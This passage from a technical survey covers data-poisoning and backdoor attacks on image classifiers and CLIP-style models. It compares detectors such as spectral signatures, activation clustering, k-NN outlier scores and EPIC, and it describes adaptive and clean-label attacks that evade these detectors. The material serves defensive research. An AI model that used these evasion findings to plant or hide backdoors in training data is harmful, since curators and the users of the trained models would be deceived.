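
| Fault | Image embedding | Gradient | Most suitable input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong label | Ordinary | Large until the model memorizes the label | Gradients from during training, or predictions by a model that hasn't trained on the image |
| Wrong label among very similar classes | Ordinary | Not tested in CleanPatrick | None reliable so far, so experts have to check |
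| Off-topic image | Often far from the rest | Small if many similar images have the same label | Embeddings, with a human check |
| Blurred or corrupted image | Unusual in some collections, very ordinary in others | Small if the model still recognizes the object | Embeddings trained on the collection, or a direct measurement of sharpness or brightness |
| Duplicate | Very close to its copy | Small, because the copy teaches the same thing | Distances between pairs of embeddings |

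The order of the checks also matters. Looking for duplicates first makes sense because a copy with the same wrong label can hide a label error, and several copies of a slide can make it look normal. Off-topic images should come next, since they have no correct label to check. The search for wrong labels then runs on a cleaner collection, and a model trained on that collection can supply the gradients.

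## When do poisoned images show up as outliers?

An attacker chooses how a poisoned image looks and can make it seem ordinary to a person, whereas blurred photographs and careless labels are accidents. A backdoor may still leave a trace in the embeddings, because the attack only works if the network learns to respond to the trigger.

Suppose an attacker adds 500 photographs of dogs, each with a small yellow square in the corner, to 5,000 images labelled "cat". The network can recognize the real cats by their ears and fur, but only the square distinguishes the planted images from correctly labelled dogs. During training, the network's later layers therefore come to respond strongly to the square, even though it covers only a few pixels. This shifts the embeddings of all 500 images in roughly the same direction, away from those of the real cats.

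### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this shift to find the poisoned images:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. For each label, collect the embeddings of its images and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these embeddings vary most, the top singular vector.
4. Score each image by the square of its position along that direction.
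5. From every label, remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the curator expects.
6. Retrain the network from scratch on the rest.

The top direction points towards the poisoned images only if they add enough variance. If a share ε of a label's images is poisoned, and the averages of the poisoned and ordinary images lie a distance d apart, the poisoned images add ε(1−ε)d² to the variance along the line between the averages. With ε = 10% and d equal to ten standard deviations of the ordinary images, this is 9 times the ordinary variance, so the poisoned images determine the top direction. With ε = 0.01% and the same distance, it is 0.01 times the ordinary variance, and the top direction will probably reflect some normal difference between cats. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if d² is at least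 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This guarantee requires a distance of about 8σ when 10% of the images are poisoned and about 24σ when 1% are.

The tests used CIFAR-10, with triggers such as a single pixel, an X or an L, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of 5,000. In one run with poisoned car images in the cat class, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second and third changed much less. The method usually removed all but a few of the poisoned images. In the worst run, 57 of 250 stayed in the data. Even then, the retrained network gave the attacker's answer for only 2.0% of images with the trigger, compared with 74.2% before the removal and 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data.

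In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), raw pixels gave no useful signal, and the lengths of the embeddings overlapped too much to separate poisoned images from good ones. The method also removes many good images, because the curator doesn't know which label the attacker chose. If the limit is 500 poisoned images, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those are good. In the paper's NIPS reviews, one reviewer remained concerned that the team hadn't tested whether harmless outliers could mislead the algorithm.

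### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also compared the images within each class, but split them into two groups instead of looking for extremes. They reduced the output of the network's last hidden layer for each image to ten numbers, then ran the clustering algorithm k-means with two clusters per class.

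Since k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, the curator also needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues proposed three:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new model without the cluster and let it classify the removed images. If it assigns most of them to one other class, they are probably poisoned. For six poisoned digit classes in MNIST, the new model assigned 90% to 98% of the removed images to the digit they really showed.
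- **Relative size.** Clean classes split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 in the worst cases. A class with 15% poisoned images usually split 85 to 15.
- **Silhouette score.** This number is higher when two clusters are better separated. It was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually at least 0.13 for poisoned ones, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly, while clustering the raw pixels was only 59% accurate. The method was also nearly perfect on traffic signs, where the attacker had put a sticky note on stop signs and labelled them as speed limits.

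### What later tests found

Both methods did much worse in a later comparison, *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023). It covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, most of which poisoned 10% of the whole training set. On average, activation clustering found 6.6% of the poisoned images and spectral signatures found 10.7%.

These averages partly reflect the test conditions. Poisoning 10% of the training set means 5,000 poisoned images, and when they all have the same label, that class gains as many images as it originally had. Activation clustering then splits the class into two clusters of about equal size, as it does with a clean class. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this high share of poison made the method fail. When they spread the poisoned images over five target classes, so that only about one image in six was poisoned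 in each, activation clustering found 87% of them on average. But it also found almost none when they poisoned 0.5% of the training set, or about 5% of the target class.

The result for spectral signatures has a different problem. The published rates imply that the method flagged only about 1,400 to 1,500 images in each of the eight attacks that changed labels to a single target, so it couldn't have found more than 30% of the 5,000 poisoned images. In one of these attacks, which blends a faint picture into the whole image, about 98% of the flagged images were poisoned. In another, which adds a smooth, low-frequency pattern, almost none were. The average hides how much the quality of the ranking depended on the trigger.

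Other tests also found that some triggers are hard to detect. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel in CIFAR-10. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that never show the trigger, and spectral signatures found none of them for most pairs of classes. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code.

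Poisoned images can also fail to show up as outliers if the network hasn't trained on them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines patterns that happen to fool networks trained on clean data. Activation clustering couldn't distinguish image sets that contained such patterns from clean sets.

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) pasted a 25 by 25 pixel patch into 320 by 320 pixel photographs. PaDiM, an anomaly detector that uses features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.64 on three datasets. This may be because the network had never learned to respond to the patch, and because PaDiM compares images location by location, which works best when the images are similar. The team's own method trains a network to compress and reconstruct ordinary photographs, then finds the window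 in each image with the largest reconstruction error. It reached 0.94 to 0.97 without training on any poisoned images, although the window in the main test was exactly the size of the patch.

### Image–caption data has no classes

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both compare images that share a label, but the image–caption pairs used to train CLIP-type models have no such labels. A caption can mention a cat, a sofa and a window, and thousands of different captions mention cats. The poisoned share of the data can also be far smaller than in the experiments on classifiers.

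In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) compared each image with a random sample of the data. They trained CLIP models on the 2.3 million images they could still download from CC3M, a collection of about 3 million web images with captions. The basic attack put a patch of black and white pixels on 0.01% of the images, about 230, and gave them captions such as "a photo of a banana". The trained model then matched any picture with the patch to "banana".

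Each image was scored using its 16 nearest neighbours among the embeddings of a random batch of 2,048 training images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, there is an 81% chance that none of the other images in the batch are poisoned. A poisoned image's nearest neighbours are then all clean, and they are far away because the network represents the trigger so strongly. A clean image usually has other clean images nearby.

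Huang and colleagues compared four scores based on these neighbours, with k = 16:

- **k-dist** is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.
- **SLOF**, the simplified local outlier factor, divides the image's k-dist by the k-dist of each of its k neighbours and averages the results. If the image's k-dist is 0.6 and its neighbours' are all 0.4, SLOF is 1.5.
- **LID**, local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how fast the number of neighbours grows as one moves away from the image. If the number within a distance r grows like r⁴, LID is 4. A high value is supposed to be suspicious.
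- **DAO**, dimensionality-aware outlier detection, raises each ratio in SLOF to the power of the neighbour's LID before averaging. In the example, a LID of 4 gives 1.5⁴ = 5.1. The exponent turns a ratio of distances into a ratio of densities, because in four dimensions a ball with 1.5 times the radius has 5.1 times the volume.

### How the detectors did

Huang and colleagues also ran an Isolation Forest with 100 trees and three detectors designed for poisoned data. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags images whose loss is unusually low early in training. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an image that still produces the same output. SafeCLIP separates safe from risky image-caption pairs during training. Huang and colleagues included only methods that work without class labels, so they didn't test spectral signatures or activation clustering. The table gives AUROC for four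 of the ten attacks on each of two image networks.

| Network and attack | Share poisoned | Isolation Forest | k-dist | SLOF | DAO | LID | Cognitive Distillation | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, patch | 0.01% | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.972 | 0.834 |
| ResNet-50, patch with correct captions | 0.07% | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.882 | 0.487 | 0.469 |
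| ResNet-50, blended cartoon | 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.549 | 0.996 | 0.570 |
| ResNet-50, three triggers and targets | 0.1% | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.971 | 0.953 | 0.781 |
| ViT, patch | 0.1% | 0.884 | 0.985 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.454 | 0.084 | 0.859 |
| ViT, patch with correct captions | 0.07% | 0.547 | 0.692 | 0.715 | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.503 | 0.442 |
| ViT, blended cartoon | 0.1% | 0.892 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.845 | 0.129 | 0.964 | 0.476 |
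| ViT, three triggers and targets | 0.1% | 0.731 | 0.783 | 0.862 | 0.868 | 0.779 | 0.517 | 0.796 |

With ResNet-50, the Isolation Forest was almost as good as the local detectors, but with ViT it was worse than them in most attacks. With ViT, poisoned images with correct captions were hard for every detector to find, though the attack that used them succeeded only 19% of the time. DAO has a better theoretical justification than SLOF but was no more accurate overall, and the simple k-dist was often the best detector with ViT. ABL scored between 0.24 and 0.65 across the ten attacks on both networks, so even its best result was little better than chance.

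SLOF detects the patch attack on ResNet-50 with an AUROC of 0.999, but catching 95% of the 230 poisoned images still requires removing 0.25% of the clean ones, or about 5,800. If the poisoned images have correct captions, catching 95% of them requires removing 11% of the clean images, or about 258,000.

However, an attack can fail even if some poisoned images remain in the training data. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and retrained the ResNet-50 model. The attack success rate, which had been between 67% and 100%, fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks. It was still 9.6% for a photo-filter trigger and 15% for the attack with three triggers and targets. Accuracy on ImageNet was about 16% to 17% before removal and changed by −1.0 to +0.5 percentage points. Removing 1% of the images was enough to make the simple patch attack fail.

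Scoring the 2.3 million images took 0.25 hours on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. On the same hardware, the Isolation Forest took about 0.3 hours, ABL 4.1 hours and Cognitive Distillation 11.2 hours. These times exclude the roughly 100 GPU-hours needed to train the CLIP model that supplies the embeddings. Because each image is compared with a batch of fixed size, the scoring time should grow in proportion to the number of images. Scoring the 5.85 billion pairs in LAION-5B would take about 2,500 GPU-hours.

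### What turned up in real data

The team then ranked CC3M's own images by DAO, without adding any poison. Many of the top-ranked images were placeholders with text such as "this image is no longer available", which websites serve in place of deleted pictures. Their captions still describe the missing pictures, so removing them does no harm. This may explain why accuracy changed so little after removing 10% of the data.

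Huang and colleagues also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, about 0.03% of the images, all with the same caption about candles "in the form of number icon". To test whether the cake worked as a trigger, they searched for a pattern that would make a model match any picture to that caption. The resulting pattern worked on 92% of ImageNet test images with their own model, and a similar search reached 99% with a public model that the open-source project OpenCLIP had trained on a larger collection. Searches for a "great white shark" pattern reached only 45% and 13%, but the comparison isn't quite fair because those searches started from random pixels, while the cake search started from a cake picture.

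Huang and colleagues call the cake an unintentional backdoor. The images probably got into the data because somebody posted many versions of one stock picture.

The random batches were important for finding the cakes. A batch of 2,048 images contains 0.7 cakes on average, so a cake's nearest neighbours are mostly other kinds of pictures. If the detector had searched all 2.3 million images for the 16 nearest neighbours, each cake would have had hundreds of close matches and would probably have ranked as ordinary.

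### Why a global and a local detector can disagree

An Isolation Forest is a global detector because it compares an image with the data as a whole. SLOF and k-dist are local because they compare an image only with its nearest neighbours. Whether a local detector finds a small cluster of poisoned images depends on how many of them are in the batch.

For example, suppose k is 16 and every clean image has a k-dist of 1. The poisoned images are 0.1 apart from each other and 10 away from the clean ones. A poisoned image then gets these scores:

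| Other poisoned images in the batch | k-dist | SLOF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 15 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 16 or more | 0.1 | 1 |

If a poisoned image has 16 or more other poisoned images in its cluster, it gets the same SLOF as a clean image and a lower k-dist, so both local detectors miss it. The Isolation Forest may still find it if the cluster lies at the outer edge of the data, because each tree's subsample would contain only about two images from the cluster. The Isolation Forest is less sensitive in a gap between two large groups of clean images, so it may miss a cluster there, while k-dist still gives the image a high score if the cluster contains fewer than 16 other poisoned images. Spectral signatures, another global method, can detect the cluster only if it adds noticeable variance, which a handful of images rarely does.

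Huang and colleagues saw the local scores fail in this way when they poisoned more of the data with the patch. These are AUROC values for ResNet-50:

| Share poisoned | Expected poisoned images per batch | k | k-dist | SLOF | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 16 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
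| 5% | 102 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 205 | 16 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.649 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 205 | 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The scores kept working at higher poisoning rates than the example predicts. At 5%, a batch should contain far more than 16 poisoned images, yet k-dist still separated them perfectly. The real clusters are probably looser than the one in the example, because the pictures under the patch differ. At 10%, SLOF and DAO broke down, but raising k to 256, more than the expected number of poisoned images in a batch, restored them. At 1%, LID ranked poisoned images as more normal than clean ones, so a curator who trusted it would have kept nearly every poisoned image. The team didn't run the Isolation Forest at these higher rates, so it may or may not have done better than SLOF at 10%.

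### Poisons that become isolated in gradient space

Some attacks use no trigger. The attacker picks one test image, such as a particular photograph of a bird, and wants the model to call it a dog. The attacker makes small changes to a few hundred correctly labelled dog photographs so that their gradients resemble the gradient the bird photograph would have with the label "dog". Training on these photographs pushes the model towards calling the bird a dog.

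Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that an attack needs only some of its poisoned images to work. They looked for the smallest subset of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images that still made the attack succeed. This subset contained only 8% of the images when the network was trained from scratch, but about 90% when only the last layer of a pretrained network was trained, because the gradient of one layer is much shorter and so easier to match.

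These effective poisons become isolated during training. Each starts from a different dog photograph, so their gradients move from the dogs towards the target along different paths. After a few epochs, before the model starts misclassifying the bird, the gradients resemble neither each other nor those of ordinary dogs. But the effective poisons don't have the highest loss or the lowest confidence in their class, and removing images by either measure mostly removed clean ones. Ranking images by gradient length would probably miss the poisons too, because it depends mainly on the model's confidence in the label.

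The team's defence, EPIC, looks for isolated gradients while the network is training:

1. Train for 10 to 30 epochs on all the data.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative images, called medoids, so that every image's gradient is as close as possible to that of some medoid. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
3. Assign every image to its nearest medoid.
4. Remove each medoid that has no other image assigned to it.
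5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

To save time, EPIC uses the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer, which takes little more computation than the loss. It keeps an image if at least one other image in its class is closest to it, even if both are far from the rest.

On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned by an attack called Gradient Matching, the defences compared as follows after 200 epochs:

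| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 3 h 22 min |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% | 2 h 33 min |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |

EPIC stopped the attack more reliably than the two older methods, but it lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 7.9 percentage points because rare and unusual clean images also have isolated gradients. It was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack with a hidden trigger, reducing its success rate from 79% to 12%. In a test that trained only the last layer on data poisoned by Bullseye Polytope, a strong attack, EPIC reduced the success rate from 86% to 1% without any loss of accuracy.

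## Why do some poisoned images pass outlier tests?

Some poisoned images pass outlier tests because the attack doesn't need them to be unusual. An attacker who expects a test can also choose images that score as normal. In most experiments so far, the attackers weren't trying to evade detection. They planted images that changed the model, and researchers then checked whether those images stood out.

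### Attackers who expect the test

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, took the attacker's side against five filters. Each filter removes the 5% of examples in each class with the highest outlier scores:

- The distance filter scores an example by its distance from the average of its class.
- The slab filter measures this distance only along the line between the two class averages.
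- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and scores each example by its loss.
- The SVD filter finds the directions that account for most of the data and scores an example by how much of it lies outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter uses the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

The team added 3% poisoned examples, applied one filter at a time, and trained a linear SVM (a simple classifier with a flat boundary) on the remaining data.

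A few poisoned examples close together can mislead the nearest-neighbour, SVD and loss filters, because each example has near neighbours, the main directions shift towards the group, and the model is more likely to fit the group. The distance and slab filters are steadier, because 3% of the data can't move a class average far. But this also lets the attacker predict the cut-off and keep the poisoned examples inside it.

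Attackers can cluster poisoned examples without weakening the attack much. Koh and colleagues proved that copies of only two examples, one per class, can change a two-class SVM as much as any varied set with the same total number of examples. The proof assumes that each filter accepts a fixed, convex region, one without dents or holes.

The table shows the SVM's test error. An attack counted as successful only if it raised this error no matter which filter the defender used.

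| Dataset | Training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (emails, spam or not) | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST, only 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | Hardly changed |

The two large increases are on text, which the model receives as word counts. The effect on images was much smaller, and the Dogfish result probably overstates it because the poisoned "photographs" were embeddings that could take any value, even one that no real photograph could produce. For the 1s and 7s, the same three researchers had already proved in 2017 that the distance and slab filters together limit the damage from so little poison.

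The attacker in these tests also knows the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. Koh and colleagues gave the attacker this knowledge because a defence should hold against a well-informed attacker. When the defender trained with a different loss function or made only one pass through the data, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter prevented much of the damage.

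The filters stopped all the older attacks that the team tried, which didn't take the filters into account. Without the distance filter, an attacker could place examples far enough away to change the model arbitrarily. But the nearest-neighbour and SVD filters added no protection against the new attacks.

Masking would also affect Isolation Forest, which wasn't one of the five filters, because a subsample of 256 images would contain seven or eight members of a tight cluster that makes up 3% of the data.

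### Clean-label poisons

A person reading the poisoned emails might notice something wrong, since a list of word counts needn't correspond to sensible text. Clean-label poisons are harder to spot by eye, and *SAGE* (2026) points out that they pass inspections that would immediately expose a wrong label.

Early clean-label attacks gave poisoned images embeddings that were unusual for their class. The attacker altered a training image so that its embedding landed next to that of the target, the test image the model was supposed to get wrong. The poisoned image then lay among images of another class. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) introduced a detector that examines an image's nearest neighbours, and it found 99% of such poisons on CIFAR-10.

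*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced Gradient Matching, which Yang and colleagues later used to test EPIC. The attack works through gradients, so the embeddings of the poisoned images can stay among those of their own class. When 1% of CIFAR-10's images were altered by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, newly trained ResNet-18 networks gave the attacker's answer 90% of the time. Two attacks based on embeddings succeeded 1% and 4% of the time in the same setting. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels gave an 80% success rate. Accuracy on other images fell by only about 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, so a validation set wouldn't reveal the attack.

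Geiping and colleagues ran an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with 4% of the training set poisoned. Judging by the counts, the class had 5,000 images, 2,000 of them poisoned. The figures are averages over six runs.

| | Removing 10% of the class | Removing 20% of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images removed by the filter | 248 | 467 |
| Poisoned images removed by random guessing | 200 | 400 |
| Good images removed by the filter | 252 | 533 |
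| Good images removed by random guessing | 300 | 600 |

Even the larger cut left 1,533 of the 2,000 poisoned images in the data. According to Geiping and colleagues, this is because the poisoned images are distributed like clean ones in the embedding space, including in their distance from the class average.

This was a hard test for an outlier detector, which relies on bad images being rare, because poisoned images made up 40% of the class. The attack also works with 500 poisoned images, or 10% of a class. The table doesn't show whether the attack still worked after filtering. In the EPIC experiments, where only 1% of the training set was poisoned, filters on embeddings did weaken this attack.

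Gradients still seem to be more useful for finding poisoned images. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) described EPIC, which removes images with isolated gradients, as the state of the art in detecting clean-label poisons.

### Embeddings that don't separate

Spectral signatures and activation clustering work if the trained network puts the planted images in a separate group. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls this the latent separability assumption. It usually holds because the network responds strongly to the trigger and can learn "yellow square means cat" as a rule separate from how it recognizes real cats.

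Researchers have designed poisoned sets in which the trigger alone doesn't determine the label. The network then has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, and the embeddings of the poisoned images mix with those of clean ones.

They tested two such adaptive attacks and six standard ones on CIFAR-10, usually with 150 poisoned images carrying the attacker's label, or 0.3% of the training set. They added two newer detectors to the comparison. SCAn tests whether the embeddings of a class are better described as one group or two, and SPECTRE uses robust statistics to estimate how clean images vary before looking for outliers. The table gives the share of those poisoned images that each detector removed, averaged over three runs.

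| Detector | Six standard attacks | Adaptive attack, blended trigger | Adaptive attack, patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% | 0% |

Spectral signatures also removed 4.5% of the clean images in the adaptive tests, so finding 10% to 13% of the poisoned ones is only a little better than chance. After SPECTRE filtered the data and the models were retrained, the adaptive attacks still succeeded on 69% and 95% of images with the trigger, compared with 77% and 98% without a defence. None of the standard attacks succeeded on more than 8% after the same filtering and retraining.

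This concealment has limits. The more the blended-trigger attack suppressed the separation, the less often it worked, with its success rate falling from 89% to 57% in the most extreme version. Hiding about 1,000 poisoned images was much harder, because the network learned a strong response to the trigger anyway. Planting fewer images was not enough by itself to hide a standard attack, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisoned images when there were only 50.

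Poisoned and clean images also still differed somewhat in their embeddings. When Qi and colleagues fitted a boundary using labels for which images were poisoned, the two groups were much closer together than in standard attacks, but they didn't overlap completely. An outlier detector has to find the direction in which the groups differ without those labels, and natural differences between cats may be larger than the difference between the groups.

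### When a backdoor looks like a natural feature

A better embedding might expose Qi's poisoned images, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise an objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that applies to any embedding. They argue that, without information about how the clean data is distributed, a backdoor trigger can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the images.

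The guarantees of robust statistics depend on what we know about clean data. Tran and colleagues' proof for spectral signatures, for example, needs an upper limit on the variance of the clean and poisoned groups. For some kinds of measurement, it is reasonable to assume that clean values roughly follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged, since they were still correct. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. But cats in hats could also turn up in a collection that nobody had tampered with. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and earlier research found that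 deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. The 798 birthday cakes that Huang and colleagues found in CC3M are another likely case.

Suppose a collection contains 500 images of cats in hats. They may come from a website that sells pet costumes, or an attacker may have uploaded the same files. An algorithm that receives only the files must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

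Khaddaj and colleagues support the claim with examples rather than a proof. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) gives a proof in another field, where engineers use recorded measurements to control a machine. It shows that a poisoned dataset can be identical to one produced without an attack, so no test of the data alone can be certain to detect poisoning. This is true even if the maximum number of corrupted measurement channels is known, but extra assumptions help, such as a long enough stretch of data that the attacker couldn't touch.

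The argument doesn't mean that every backdoor is undetectable. A yellow square on 500 images is easy to find if one assumes that such squares are rare in honest photographs. The argument means that a detector has to rely on some assumption of this kind, and an attack that violates it can get through:

| Detector | Assumption | Result that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Poisoned examples have few close neighbours | Koh and colleagues got past it by clustering the poison |
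| Distance from the class average | Examples must lie far out to do serious damage | Koh and colleagues raised the error on Enron to 24% from inside the limit |
| Loss filter | The trained model fits poisoned examples badly | Koh and colleagues designed poison that the model fits well |
| Deep k-NN | Poisoned images lie among images of another class | The poisoned images of Geiping and colleagues are distributed like their own class |
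| Isolation Forest | Random cuts isolate poisoned images quickly | In Huang and colleagues' tests with ViT, it did little better than chance on patches with correct captions |
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn, SPECTRE | Poisoned images form a separate group in the embeddings | Qi and colleagues made the groups mix |

Other defences have the same problem. Some look for small triggers, so they can miss a larger one such as a hat. Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL) assumes that poisoned images don't help the model on clean ones, which can be false for poisoned images with correct labels.

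### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues chose one that depends on the attack's success. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with the feature when k of the training images have it. The output here is the margin, which is high when the model clearly prefers the label to every other class. The strength of the feature is

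s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the gain from one more training image with the feature. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps the model a lot with that breed, whereas one more picture with grass in it changes little.

A backdoor that works must be strong for some number of poisoned images. If the average margin on images with the trigger is −5 without any poisoned training images and +5 with 500, each poisoned image adds 0.02 on average, so the strength must reach at least 0.02 somewhere between 0 and 500. The team further assumes that, at the particular k where they measure strength, the backdoor is stronger than every other feature that occurs in the same number of images. They argue that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would then have no reason to single out the attacker's.

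They had to measure a feature's strength without knowing which feature to look for. For each attack they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the output on each image from which images were in the training set. The weights show how much including one image in training raises the output on another. Poisoned images raise the outputs on each other, so the weights among them are unusually large. Finding the group with the largest weights exactly is too slow, so they ran a simple search many times and scored each image by how often it ended up in the result. In most tests they then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores.

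The table gives the accuracy on images with the trigger after retraining, for four of the eight attacks. A successful defence brings this accuracy close to the accuracy on clean images, which was about 87% without any defence.

| Attack and share poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
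| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | – | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature method worked in all eight tests, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. ISPL lowered it less and did slightly better in six of the tests. SPECTRE hardly helped against wrong labels here, although it had removed nearly all the standard poisons in Qi's tests. The figures don't transfer between the two set-ups, because the network was different and the share of poison was at least five times higher here.

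In one test with 5% poison, the assumption failed at first. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the network to fully learn the backdoor, so one more had almost no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Even when calculated with the true list of poisoned images, the strength estimate separated them from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.61. With subsets of 30% of the data, the AUROC rose to 0.99. Khaddaj and colleagues could see the problem because they had planted the poison themselves, but a curator would have to choose the subset size without knowing how many images are poisoned.

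Even a collection that nobody has poisoned has a strongest feature. The images with the highest scores may then be a rare dog breed or the cats in hats, and the curator loses good images by removing them. The eight tests also didn't include an adaptive attack like those of Qi and colleagues.

### Newer detectors

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, still describes filtering out anomalous examples as a dominant defence before training. Several recent papers have tried to overcome earlier failures of this approach.

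One of them appears to contradict Khaddaj's argument. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, prove that a poisoning attack that works necessarily leaves a statistically detectable difference. However, their detector tests whether a data source that was once clean has since been poisoned, so the clean version supplies the information that Khaddaj argues is missing. Someone who scrapes the web for the first time has no such version. The proof also guarantees only that a fast algorithm does better than guessing. In their experiments on CIFAR and on traffic signs, the test's error rates were within about 1.2 percentage points of the best existing method's. Esfandiari and colleagues also object that the guarantee for the strongest-feature method holds only if the search problem is solved exactly, which takes far too long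 in practice.

Other papers focus on adaptive attacks. *TED-LaST* (2025) proposes a finer-grained detector because existing ones can fail when an attacker suppresses the separation in the embeddings, and notes that attackers can use the same tricks with many kinds of poisoned data. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests its detector on Qi's attack with the blended trigger and on a new attack in which the trigger for the class "dog" is a dog's face. The new attack is close to the case that worried Khaddaj and colleagues, because its trigger consists of the class's own natural features. But the detector judges whether a trained model has a backdoor, so a positive result doesn't identify which images to remove.

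Poisons that look ordinary are also a problem outside image data. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes poisoning the training data of malware detectors with working program files that resemble normal ones. The attack still succeeded 82% to 87% of the time on average against six defences, including spectral signatures and a loss filter.

*TraceGuard* (2026) provides the most direct recent test on image–caption data. It adapts three attacks to evade its filter, which relies partly on how well an image's neighbours agree with its caption's neighbours. In one version of the adaptation, filtering still reduced the success rate of BadCLIP++ to 4–9% and that of MP-Nav to 0.7%. When the adaptation also altered the images, both attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even without the filter, so the changes meant to evade it had made them largely ineffective. The third attack, TGB, became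 harder to detect and remained as effective as before.

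## Can influence scores or confirmed examples find the poisons that outlier tests miss?

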